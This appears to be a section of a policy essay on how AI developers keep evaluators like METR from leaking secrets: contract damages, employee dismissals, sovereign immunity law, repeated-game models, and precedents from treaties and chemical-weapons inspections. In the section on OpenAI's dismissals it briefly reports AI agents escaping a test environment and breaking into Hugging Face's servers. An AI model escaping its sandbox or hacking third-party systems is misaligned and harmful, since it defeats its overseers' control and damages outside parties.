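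The threat of damages may therefore be enough to discourage small leaks for personal profit, but it cannot explain why a developer trusts a nonprofit with its most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave six METR employees access even though METR could hardly compensate it for the loss of a major training method, so Anthropic must also be relying on something other than damages.

No developer is widely known to have sued an evaluator over a broken access agreement, but developers have good reasons to stay out of court even after a breach. A lawsuit would draw attention to the leak, and the developer would have to describe the secret to the judge and the other side, even if the court sealed the papers. The public might also see the suit as an attempt to silence a critic. Some contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which outsiders may never hear about.

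### OpenAI's dismissals

An employer can enforce its information rules much faster than a court can. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

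In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not publish the details.

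The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and the three say he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

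In a letter of 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations on outside evaluators, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. That counts against their fear, but outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the evidence, and METR declined to comment.

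Whoever is right, OpenAI did not have to prove anything to a judge before it acted. Forlini quotes Korbak's description of a meeting with the head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. Press accounts from that week mention no lawsuit by either side. OpenAI acted similarly in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The main official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*.

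A developer cannot dismiss Lena, because she works for someone else. It can cancel her credentials, refuse to admit her again and complain to her employer. But dismissing its own staff still affects her work. Engineers who believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator will tell evaluators less, even where the access agreement allows it.

### A foreign government in the evaluator's place

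Now suppose that Lena works for a Chinese government institute, tests an American model and gives the filter's design to a Chinese company. If the developer sues the institute in the United States, it must first overcome the immunity that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives foreign states and their agencies. The Act, as published by GovInfo, allows a suit only if a listed exception applies. If one does, the claimant can sue the state much as it would sue a private party, as Arnold & Porter's *Can You Be Sued Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act?* (2021) explains.

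Until recently, a Chinese developer could not have brought the reverse case against an American agency in a Chinese court, because China held that states were absolutely immune, even in business disputes. NPC Observer's *China to Allow Some Suits Against Foreign States* (2023) recounts the best-known test, in which an American company, FG Hemisphere, tried to enforce arbitral awards against the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's highest court upheld Congo's immunity in 2011.

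*The Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign State Immunity* (2023), in force since 1 January 2024, lets Chinese courts hear some cases about a foreign state's non-governmental acts, which they could not do before. Dodge (2024), in *China's Foreign State Immunity Law*, gives a practical reason for the change. The old rule kept Chinese claimants from suing foreign states at home, although foreigners could sue China abroad. The Chinese and US laws now look similar, but several differences matter for an access agreement.

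| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to be sued | Explicit or implied | Express, for example in a treaty or written agreement, or shown by taking part in a case |
| Choosing local law in the contract | Some courts treat this as implied consent | Not consent |
| Test for commercial activity | The nature of the act, not its purpose | Both nature and purpose |
| Arbitration | Exception applies if, for example, the hearing is in the US or a treaty covers the award | Exception covers commercial and investment disputes |
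| Intellectual property | No separate exception | Exception for infringement inside China of rights protected by Chinese law |
| Individual officials | Outside the act | Covered when they exercise sovereign authority |

In an American court, the commercial exception to sovereign immunity gives the developer a reasonable argument. The Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that Argentina had acted commercially in issuing bonds, whatever its motive, because private parties issue such debt too. Private organisations also sign NDAs and test AI models. The activity must be linked to the United States, but a direct effect there of something done abroad can be enough.

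The institute would answer that the developer's real complaint is espionage. It could cite *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), in which an American recruited in the United States by a Saudi state hospital alleged that the police had jailed and tortured him after he reported safety defects there. The Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because his claims rested on police conduct and not on his recruitment. A developer would therefore do better to base its case on the broken contract than on what Chinese intelligence did with the secret. The act's exception for wrongful damage to property offers little help, because it excludes claims for deceit and interference with contract rights.

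If CAISI leaked a Chinese developer's secret, the developer would have a harder time in a Chinese court. CAISI would argue that it tests models for public safety and national security, and Chinese courts take purpose into account. The developer could invoke the intellectual-property exception, since China's Civil Code treats trade secrets as intellectual property. But that exception covers only infringement within China, so it would not apply to a leak in Washington.

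Politics could also affect the outcome. China's Foreign Ministry can give courts its opinion on issues of major national interest, and courts must accept its certificates on certain facts. Dodge compares this with American practice between 1952 and 1976, when the State Department decided more than 100 immunity cases and foreign governments often pressed it to rule their way. China can also withhold immunity from a state that gives China less protection than Chinese law provides. Zhang warns in *China's Procedural Innovations in State Immunity* that freezing a state's assets under this rule could provoke retaliation.

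The developer could instead sue a government in that government's own courts, where foreign-state immunity does not apply. The US Court of Federal Claims hears contract claims against the United States, including claims by foreigners from countries where Americans can sue the government. But a memorandum that creates no enforceable duties would not support such a claim. Prosecuting the official would also be hard, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Lena would be safe once she had flown home, and a diplomat would be immune from prosecution even before leaving.

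### Taking a ruling across the border

Even after winning in one country, the developer may have to collect in the other. The United States and China have no treaty that obliges them to enforce each other's court judgments, and their courts have done so inconsistently. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million over a helicopter crash. In 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that case as evidence of reciprocity when it enforced a California judgment. But in 2021 a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment, ruling that China's courts did not provide due process. An appeals court revived the case a year later.

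These were private disputes, and a Chinese court would be much less likely to enforce an American judgment against a Chinese ministry. Under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, judges may also refuse to enforce the part of a foreign award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. That could remove the extra damages that made the American penalty large enough to deter a breach.

Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which the United States joined in 1970 and China in 1987, courts must enforce foreign awards unless one of a short list of objections applies, for example that a party had no chance to present its case or that enforcement would violate public policy. Before refusing to enforce a foreign award, a Chinese court must refer the question to higher courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court, which makes refusal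 by a local judge less likely.

The convention was designed mainly for business disputes, however, and both countries apply it only to relationships that their own law regards as commercial. When China joined, its Supreme People's Court excluded disputes between foreign investors and the host government. A state evaluator could argue that a safety test is also a public function, not a commercial one. If that argument succeeded, the developer might be unable to use either the convention or the arbitration exception in China's immunity law.

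Seizing a state's property is even harder, because a state that agrees to be sued does not automatically agree to seizure. Under the provisions published by GovInfo, a claimant in the United States can normally seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it for commercial activity there and one other condition is met, such as a waiver, a confirmed arbitral award or a link between the property and the claim. Freezing the property before judgment requires an explicit waiver. Central bank reserves and military property have extra protection under a section reproduced by CustomsMobile.

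China's rules are similar. Without a specific waiver or property set aside for the purpose, a claimant who wins in a Chinese court can seize only commercial property in China that is connected to the case. Embassy bank accounts cannot be seized. A foreign AI institute might own little in the host country beyond laptops and office furniture, so a developer could win its case and find nothing worth seizing.

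A developer cannot take a claim to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, because only states can bring cases there. Its government would have to take up the claim, and both states must have consented to the court's jurisdiction. States can consent for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration. The United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its general declaration, and the People's Republic of China has none in force. If a state ignores a judgment, the other can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

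### Would a waiver and an arbitration clause be enough?

A government that wanted access could remove many of these obstacles in writing by accepting arbitration in a neutral city, waiving immunity from both suit and seizure, and declaring that the test is a commercial activity. China's law recognises express consent in a written agreement. Mondaq's *Treatment of sovereign immunity under the laws of Hong Kong* notes that contractual waivers can now work in Hong Kong too, whereas the state previously had to waive immunity before the court itself. Arbitrators can also hear the case in private, which would help protect the developer's secrets.

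Such terms would considerably improve the odds of enforcement. If, again only for illustration, they raised the chance from 0.02 to 0.2, the necessary penalty would fall from $5 billion to $500 million, given a 0.5 chance of detection and a gain of $50 million. A large state could pay that, unlike a nonprofit, but it would be hard to get the state to agree to such a sum and then to pay it. Federal law requires an American agency's arbitration agreement to state a maximum award, so CAISI would have to set a limit in advance on what it would pay for a breach, and its lawyers would presumably want a low one.

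The assumed gain may also be far too small. A method that helped a country's AI industry catch up with its main rival could be worth billions. If it were worth $5 billion, the same probabilities would require a penalty above $50 billion. The breach would also be harder to detect, because a state could pass the secret to a company through its intelligence services, leaving the developer with no witness. Without proof, an arbitrator cannot penalize the breach, whatever the parties have waived.

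Argentina's dispute with its creditors shows how much a state's waiver of immunity can help a creditor enforce a contract. Argentina had waived immunity in the contracts for bonds on which it defaulted in 2001. NML Capital, a hedge fund that held some of the bonds, won judgments in New York and then looked around the world for Argentine assets to seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered the ship's release because warships are immune. NML made more progress in New York, where a judge barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid NML. Argentina still refused to pay NML and defaulted again in 2014. A new government settled in 2016, largely because it wanted to borrow abroad again.

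## How far can reputation and repeated dealings replace a court?

Argentina settled with NML because it wanted to borrow again. A party that wants future deals may keep an agreement even when no court can force it to. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) gave the basic rule that a party walks away if and only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain, in present value, by continuing.

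Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied this logic to a firm that could secretly sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones. They assumed that no court would help the customers, but that every customer would hear of a fraud and stop buying. Even then, a firm selling at the ordinary competitive price would cheat, because that price only covers its costs and it loses nothing when the customers leave. The firm stays honest if customers pay a high enough premium that its future profits are worth more than the extra it could make by cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, one period of cheating must earn less than 21 times the profit from one period of honest trade.

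METR takes no fee from developers, so its reward for keeping their secrets must be something else, such as early access to models, findings nobody else can publish, and influence over safety standards. An evaluator with shallow access gets little of this and so has little to lose. Deeper access therefore puts more of the developer's secrets at risk but also gives the evaluator more reason to protect them.

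### The condition for keeping an agreement

Suppose a developer and an evaluator deal with each other once per major model. In each round, the evaluator gets a payoff of R if both keep the terms. If it cheats, it gets T in that round, but only P in every later round because the developer stops cooperating. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It is lower if the evaluator is impatient or if the dealings might end for a reason other than cheating.

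An honest evaluator earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A cheat earns T + δP/(1−δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. If the evaluator discounts the future only because the dealings might end, a δ of 0.5 means it expects two rounds, counting the present one. If the temptation T rises to 50, δ must be at least about 0.96, or roughly 25 expected rounds. At two major models a year, 25 rounds would take more than 12 years, far longer than METR or Apollo Research has existed.

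The developer may also fail to notice a breach. Suppose it notices each one with probability m, and the evaluator goes on cheating until caught. The value of cheating, V, is then T + δ[mP/(1−δ) + (1−m)V]. Solving for V and comparing it with R/(1−δ) gives

*m ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P))*

At δ = 0.9 and with the first set of payoffs, m must be at least about 0.11, so the developer needs to notice only one breach in nine. The requirement is this low because a persistent cheat risks the whole relationship in every round. But a leaked idea may be harder to notice. At the detection rate of 0.05 used earlier for an idea that someone remembers and repeats, δ would have to exceed 0.95. With T = 50 and δ = 0.9, m would have to be 2.6. A probability cannot exceed 1, so cheating would have the higher payoff even if detection were certain.

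### Why stolen weights break the model

Stealing a model's weights raises T, perhaps by so much that one theft is worth more than all later tests together. It also raises P, because the thief no longer needs the developer's permission to study the model. If P rises from 1 to 3, the same as R, the required δ is 1 whatever the size of T. The evaluator would then have to value the distant future exactly as much as today, and no evaluator is that patient.

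Klein and Leffler set this problem aside by assuming, in a footnote, that firms and customers can cheat each other on quality or payment but cannot steal. A developer can't make that assumption. A stolen model might lose value as better ones appeared, which would bring P back down, but by then the thief could have used it for months and learned from it how to build the next one.

The temptation also depends on who is testing. A nonprofit that builds no models could hardly use a model's weights without destroying itself, while a government could hand them to its country's AI industry. Giving METR access can therefore be safe when giving a foreign ministry the same access would be reckless, even if both are equally patient. Under structured access, reputation has to protect only what the evaluator sees, saves or remembers.

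### Laboratory evidence

A high δ makes cooperation possible, but mutual cheating remains an equilibrium because a side that expects the other to cheat gains nothing by being honest. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experimental data on how often people cooperate. The data came from 15 papers and covered 32 versions of the game, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Pairs of subjects chose whether to cooperate or defect, with money at stake. In the repeated versions, the pair played another round with a probability the subjects knew, which served as δ. Other pairs played a single round, so their δ was zero. Subjects played many games, which gave them time to learn.

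The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round of a game.

| Conditions | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ too low to sustain cooperation | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ high enough to sustain it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| δ high enough even for someone who thinks the partner is as likely to cheat as not | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Subjects learned to cheat when δ was too low. When δ was high enough, only about half cooperated, and the rate varied widely with the payoffs. In the seventh game, for instance, the cooperation rate ranged from 30% to 86% across versions with the same δ of 0.875.

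One reason is that people worry about being the only honest party. The basic condition leaves out the payoff in that case, S, because it assumes that the partner will cooperate. If a party thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will always cheat, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T−R+P−S)/(T−S). With the first set of payoffs and S = 0, δ must be at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. If S is −20, because a betrayed developer loses a valuable secret, δ must be at least 0.92. A developer may therefore refuse a deal that both sides would have kept.

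Poor information also reduces cooperation. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, each player privately received an unreliable signal of what the partner had done. Subjects cooperated in 78% of opening rounds when the signal was right 90% of the time, but in only 44% when it was right 60% of the time. The lower rate is about what the reviewers would expect if the pair met only once. Players tended to be more lenient in games with noisy signals, and some waited for two or three bad signals before retaliating. A developer with an ambiguous log entry might also wait, which would avoid needless quarrels but give a careful leaker more time.

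People also cheat more when they know a round is the last. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research have fixed lengths, so much of what deters cheating in them is the hope of another assessment. Lena's employer may expect to test models for years, but her own last round comes when she leaves for the rival.

The subjects were mostly students playing for modest sums, and they could not sign contracts or sue. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often METR or a government would cheat. But the experiments show that a deal can fail even when both sides would gain from keeping it.

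### When many partners share the news

Someone who cheats one partner has more to lose if others hear about it. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, used this to control their overseas agents, who could steal goods or misreport prices. The traders formed a coalition whose members shared news of misconduct, so an agent who cheated one of them could expect to lose the business of the others.

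Greif's evidence comes largely from letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In one case, word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him, although nobody had charged him in court.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows the coalition existed and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. They also read Abūn's letter as evidence that someone had accused him in court.

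Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* that the "court" in the letter is a *majlis*, a word for any place where people gather. In all the works his critics cite, he counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He adds that he never denied the traders used courts, and that courts also helped reputation work by making misconduct public.

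Greif's reading of the letter seems stronger, but his count of lawsuits is less conclusive. Traders may have paid their debts because they feared a lawsuit, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the surviving papers are too biased a sample to show how much the courts mattered. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the merchants' letters and offers a third explanation, that local clusters of traders, joined by a few strong long-distance ties, could have spread news easily enough to enforce deals with little or no help from courts. All three accounts give reputation some role and differ mainly on whether it could enforce deals without courts.

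Without news of how people have behaved, a group may not be able to punish anyone. In another experiment in the review by Dal Bó and Fréchette, subjects in groups of six or 14 met a random, anonymous partner in each round and knew nothing of that person's past. They could in theory have sustained cooperation by defecting against everyone once they had met a cheat, but after a little experience they cooperated about as rarely as people who meet only once.

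AI developers are few and staff move between them, so rumours probably spread. But a developer that discovers a leak has good reason to keep quiet about it, and an NDA may prevent the evaluator from defending itself in detail. A false rumour can also do lasting harm. Abūn eventually cleared his name, according to a historian whom Greif quotes, but he had little success rebuilding his network.

### Evaluators who need several developers

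For its Frontier Risk Report, METR needed access from four companies. Suppose it would lose all four if it betrayed one. With n developers, the condition for honesty becomes

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + n(R − P))*

With n = 4, the required δ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 under the first set of payoffs, and from 0.96 to about 0.85 when T = 50. This helps explain why a developer might trust METR with secrets worth far more than METR could pay in damages. The effect disappears if the evaluator betrays all four developers at once, because the gain then grows as fast as the loss. It also depends on the other three hearing about the breach and believing it.

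The same dependence can make an evaluator too polite. A developer can withhold the next invitation over a harsh report as well as a leak, and an outsider may not be able to tell which was the reason. METR's softened approach in its Frontier Risk Report is one example of this politeness. Working with several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but all of them may prefer a lenient evaluator.

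Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this kind of bias among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a randomised trial, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. METR differs from the Gujarat auditors in important ways, since it takes no fee and publishes its reasoning, but AI developers still choose which evaluators get access, just as the factories chose their auditors.

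An evaluator also has a reputation with readers to protect, and a developer gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes. The same report also reached an unwelcome conclusion about rogue deployments, yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR embedded roles later in 2026. So criticism does not automatically end access, at least for the best-known evaluator. A newer evaluator with no public following would have more reason to fear losing access.

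### Do states have one reputation or several?

International lawyers have long hoped that reputation could enforce treaties as courts enforce contracts. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) sets out a simple version of the theory. A state that keeps its word can make more credible promises, so others offer it more in return. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of complying is below some level X, and one with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y.

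In Guzman's theory, a state's reputation changes only when it does something unexpected. Iceland's reputation would not improve if it promised not to invade Lesotho and kept its promise, because nobody expected an invasion. A state also loses little by breaking a promise that everyone expected it to break. This is a problem for access agreements between the United States and China, because each already expects the other to spy. A leak by an evaluator might therefore do little further damage to its government's reputation. Keeping an agreement that required a real sacrifice would be more surprising and could improve that reputation.

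Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, think reputation does less to make states keep their agreements than most of its advocates suppose, because a state has several reputations. They compare the state to a teenager who botches a website for a neighbour who has known him for years. The neighbour concludes that he is bad at programming but still trusts him to look after the house. Similarly, when a state breaks a treaty, others should lose confidence only in agreements that the state values no more highly and that become burdensome for similar reasons.

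Guzman answers that several reputations are still worth protecting. A state known for keeping trade agreements has a reason to keep the next one, whatever its record on the environment. This seems right, but it means that the penalty for a breach is smaller. If China broke an AI access agreement, American officials would have reason to doubt its promises on cyber espionage but much less reason to doubt its promises on air safety.

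The second part of Downs and Jones's argument is a problem for any plan to build trust through small steps. A state that breaks a minor agreement may still keep a major one, because it has more to lose by breaking it. But the temptation to cheat may also be larger in a major agreement, so keeping a minor one is also weak evidence of what the state will do. Downs and Jones cite a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player earns trust while the stakes are low and exploits it when they are high.

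States also tend to forgive. Downs and Jones note that states hardly ever punish a breach by abandoning the treaty and refusing any similar one for good, since that would hurt the victims too. A shorter punishment can still deter cheating when the temptation is small. With R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the cheat loses more from two rounds without cooperation than it gained by cheating. With T = 50, it gains more than it would lose even if cooperation never resumed.

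Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, adds that the governments making these decisions rarely expect to last as long as their states. A president about to leave office may care little about a reputation that a successor will inherit. The successor may also find that reputation easy to repair if foreigners blame the breach on the last administration. In the repeated game, a state whose δ is 0.95 may be run by a government whose δ is 0.6.

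*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that participants in this debate underestimate the harm to those who break security commitments, because others may come to see the offender as a threat as well as an unreliable partner. Two episodes between the United States and China partly illustrate how these forces work together.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It had no court or inspectors, though the two governments set up regular talks and a hotline.

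The security company FireEye counted about 60 intrusions by China-based groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye linked it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before the summit the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. FireEye's count is also imperfect, because hackers who became more careful would have been harder to detect.

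The record soon came into dispute. In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

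Telser's rule fits this sequence fairly well. In 2015 China stood to lose from sanctions and a failed summit. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from good behaviour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because American trade officials complained of continuing theft in March 2018, before the tariffs resulting from their inquiry took effect.

Evidence that reputation worked as Guzman describes is harder to find. Much of the pressure in 2015 came from threatened sanctions, and Downs and Jones distinguish such coercion from a loss of trust. In January 2020, just over a year after accusing China of breaking the pledge, the United States signed a trade agreement with it that included new promises on trade secrets. The alleged breach therefore did not prevent China from reaching another agreement, even on the same subject. It may have led to worse terms for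 China, though, since the United States kept many of its tariffs and reserved the right to impose more.

The pledge distinguished commercial espionage from security espionage, which would be hard to do for AI. A method for training a better model could help both a company's sales and a military's cyber operations. A government caught passing on such a method could say it had collected the method for national security, which the 2015 wording did not forbid.

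### The nuclear laboratories

In the mid-1990s, the United States and China tried something closer to an exchange of evaluators. Scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began unclassified work with their Chinese counterparts on verifying arms control and protecting nuclear material. During the visits, each side repeatedly met people who knew the other's most closely guarded secrets. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

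The exchanges stopped in 1999. That May, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. China denied it. The same month, after NATO bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, China suspended arms control talks with the United States. Congress then tightened the rules on foreign visitors to the laboratories.

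The best-known allegation concerned information about the W-88 warhead, which China had apparently obtained by the late 1980s, before the programme began. American intelligence agencies concluded in a 1999 assessment that espionage had probably helped China develop its weapons, but they could not tell how much it had contributed compared with published material, contacts between scientists and China's own work. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with mishandling secret files, but never with passing them to China. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised to him.

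The damage stayed largely within one subject, as Downs and Jones would predict. In November 1999, six months after the Cox report, the United States and China agreed terms for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and in 2000 Congress voted for permanent normal trade relations. Suspicion spread easily from warhead espionage to a related programme on nuclear safeguards, but much less to trade. In a later work quoted by Brewster, Guzman also allows for this, comparing reputational damage to ripples on a lake that weaken with distance from the point of impact.

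For an evaluator, it is more worrying that the programme ended without public proof that anyone had used it to steal a warhead design. The repeated-game condition above allows for unnoticed breaches but not for false alarms. If each round carries a 10% chance that an unfounded accusation ends the dealings for good, then at δ = 0.9, with R = 3 and P = 1, the value of staying in the relationship falls from 20 to about 10.5. Both sides then have less to lose by cheating, even if neither has done so yet.

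The two governments eventually worked together on nuclear security again. In 2016, 17 years after the laboratory exchanges stopped, they opened a jointly developed training centre in Beijing.

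## Which treaties protect company secrets shown to foreign officials?

Some treaties let foreign officials into private factories, so the states that wrote them had to decide what those officials may repeat. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fullest rules. It bans chemical weapons and has bound both the United States and China since it came into force in April 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both ink and mustard gas. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague therefore visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. A plant's owner could lose the advantage of a valuable process if an inspector described it to a competitor.

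### What a chemical weapons inspector may see and repeat

The convention's counterpart to an NDA is the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may ask only for what they need to do their job and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. They may not pass on what they learn about a country to anyone outside the OPCW's secretariat, including their own government.

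Each inspector also signs a personal secrecy agreement that lasts throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. A term like that would cover Lena's move to a rival company after one year. The annex separately forbids former staff to disclose secrets and sets no end date, so an inspector who disclosed one in the sixth year after leaving would break the annex's rules but not the signed agreement.

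The inspected country can refuse a proposed inspector, and it gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone receives clearance to see confidential information about it. OpenAI has a similar right to approve each Transluce employee.

The convention also lets a country limit what inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. The detailed rules apply to challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to a suspicious site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and it may ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not break the treaty. Under the current OPCW confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), no state may use secrecy to conceal a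 violation.

The nearest thing to prepublication review is the inspected country's right to comment. Inspectors have ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The country receives the report immediately and can attach written comments, but it cannot remove findings. If necessary, the secretariat rewrites confidential details in a less sensitive form before other governments see them.

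This gives inspectors more independence than METR had in June 2026, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. But their reports go mostly to governments. The OPCW may publish general information about its work, but to release anything else it needs the consent of the country concerned or must follow strict procedures. An AI evaluator who accepted the same terms could report an unwelcome finding to other states and still be unable to tell the public.

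### What happens after a leak

Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever its motive or consequences. If a member state alleges one, the Director-General, who heads the organisation, must investigate. The Director-General can suspend the suspect or stop their pay during the inquiry, and can discipline them afterwards. Former staff are harder to punish, but they can face a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of benefits such as provident fund money. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive the leaker's immunity so that a national court can try them.

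A state unhappy with the result can turn to the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members come from a list of people nominated by governments, four from each of five world regions. The commission tries to mediate, and if that fails, it writes a non-binding report. It can give a binding ruling only in a dispute between two states that agreed to this when they referred the case.

A company cannot bring a case to the commission, though its government may nominate company representatives for the Director-General to consult during an investigation. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to national governments. A chemical maker whose best process was leaked could therefore receive no compensation, even if the inspector were punished.

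The best-known test of these rules involved evidence from a war rather than a trade secret. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, the OPCW concluded that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon. In May 2019, an internal document questioning part of the evidence appeared online. In February 2020, investigators appointed by the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The two had accused the organisation of suppressing dissent, an accusation its Director-General rejected. Outsiders could not see all the evidence, as with OpenAI's dismissals.

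A hostile state may be able to steal secrets without an inspector's help. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters and expelled them. Russia, a member of the OPCW, denied trying to hack it. Neither affair is known to have reached the Confidentiality Commission.

### A claim against one's own government

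In 1998 Congress gave American companies the remedy that the convention lacks. Under section 6713 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, a company that loses a secret in an inspection can claim compensation from the US government, which then tries to recover the money abroad. The State Department handles the first stage because *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) designates it as the national authority for the convention. A company could file a claim, for example, if an inspector copied a catalyst recipe at its Texas plant and a foreign competitor started using it.

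1. The company notifies the State Department that it intends to sue, at least one year before it files the claim.
2. During that year, the department pursues whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers necessary.
3. If these fail, the company sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for taking its property without just compensation. The inspector may be a foreigner employed by an international body, but the law makes the United States answerable for what the inspector did.
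4. The company has to present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody rebuts it, that an inspector took or revealed the recipe. The government then has to disprove it. The judge considers, among other things, how valuable the recipe was, who else could have obtained it, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.
5. If the company wins, the US Treasury pays. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity.

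The company no longer has to overcome a foreign state's immunity or find that state's assets. The theft is also easier to prove, which is especially valuable when the stolen thing is an idea. The company doesn't have to show who ordered the theft, and a competitor's suspiciously similar product can count as evidence.

The Attorney General can then sue the inspector's home country in a federal court in Washington to recover the money, if the inspector acted on that country's orders and it refuses to reimburse the United States. The law also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. A government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on arms sales, limits on exports of controlled technology, a ban on credit from American banks, and the loss of landing rights for its state-owned airlines.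 The United States can suspend the sanctions if the offender pays in full, and the president can waive those on a government for reasons of national security.

Some of these threats would mean little to China because the United States has barred most arms exports to it since the crackdown of 1989. Losing bank credit and landing rights would hurt more, but a president negotiating over trade or Taiwan might well use the waiver.

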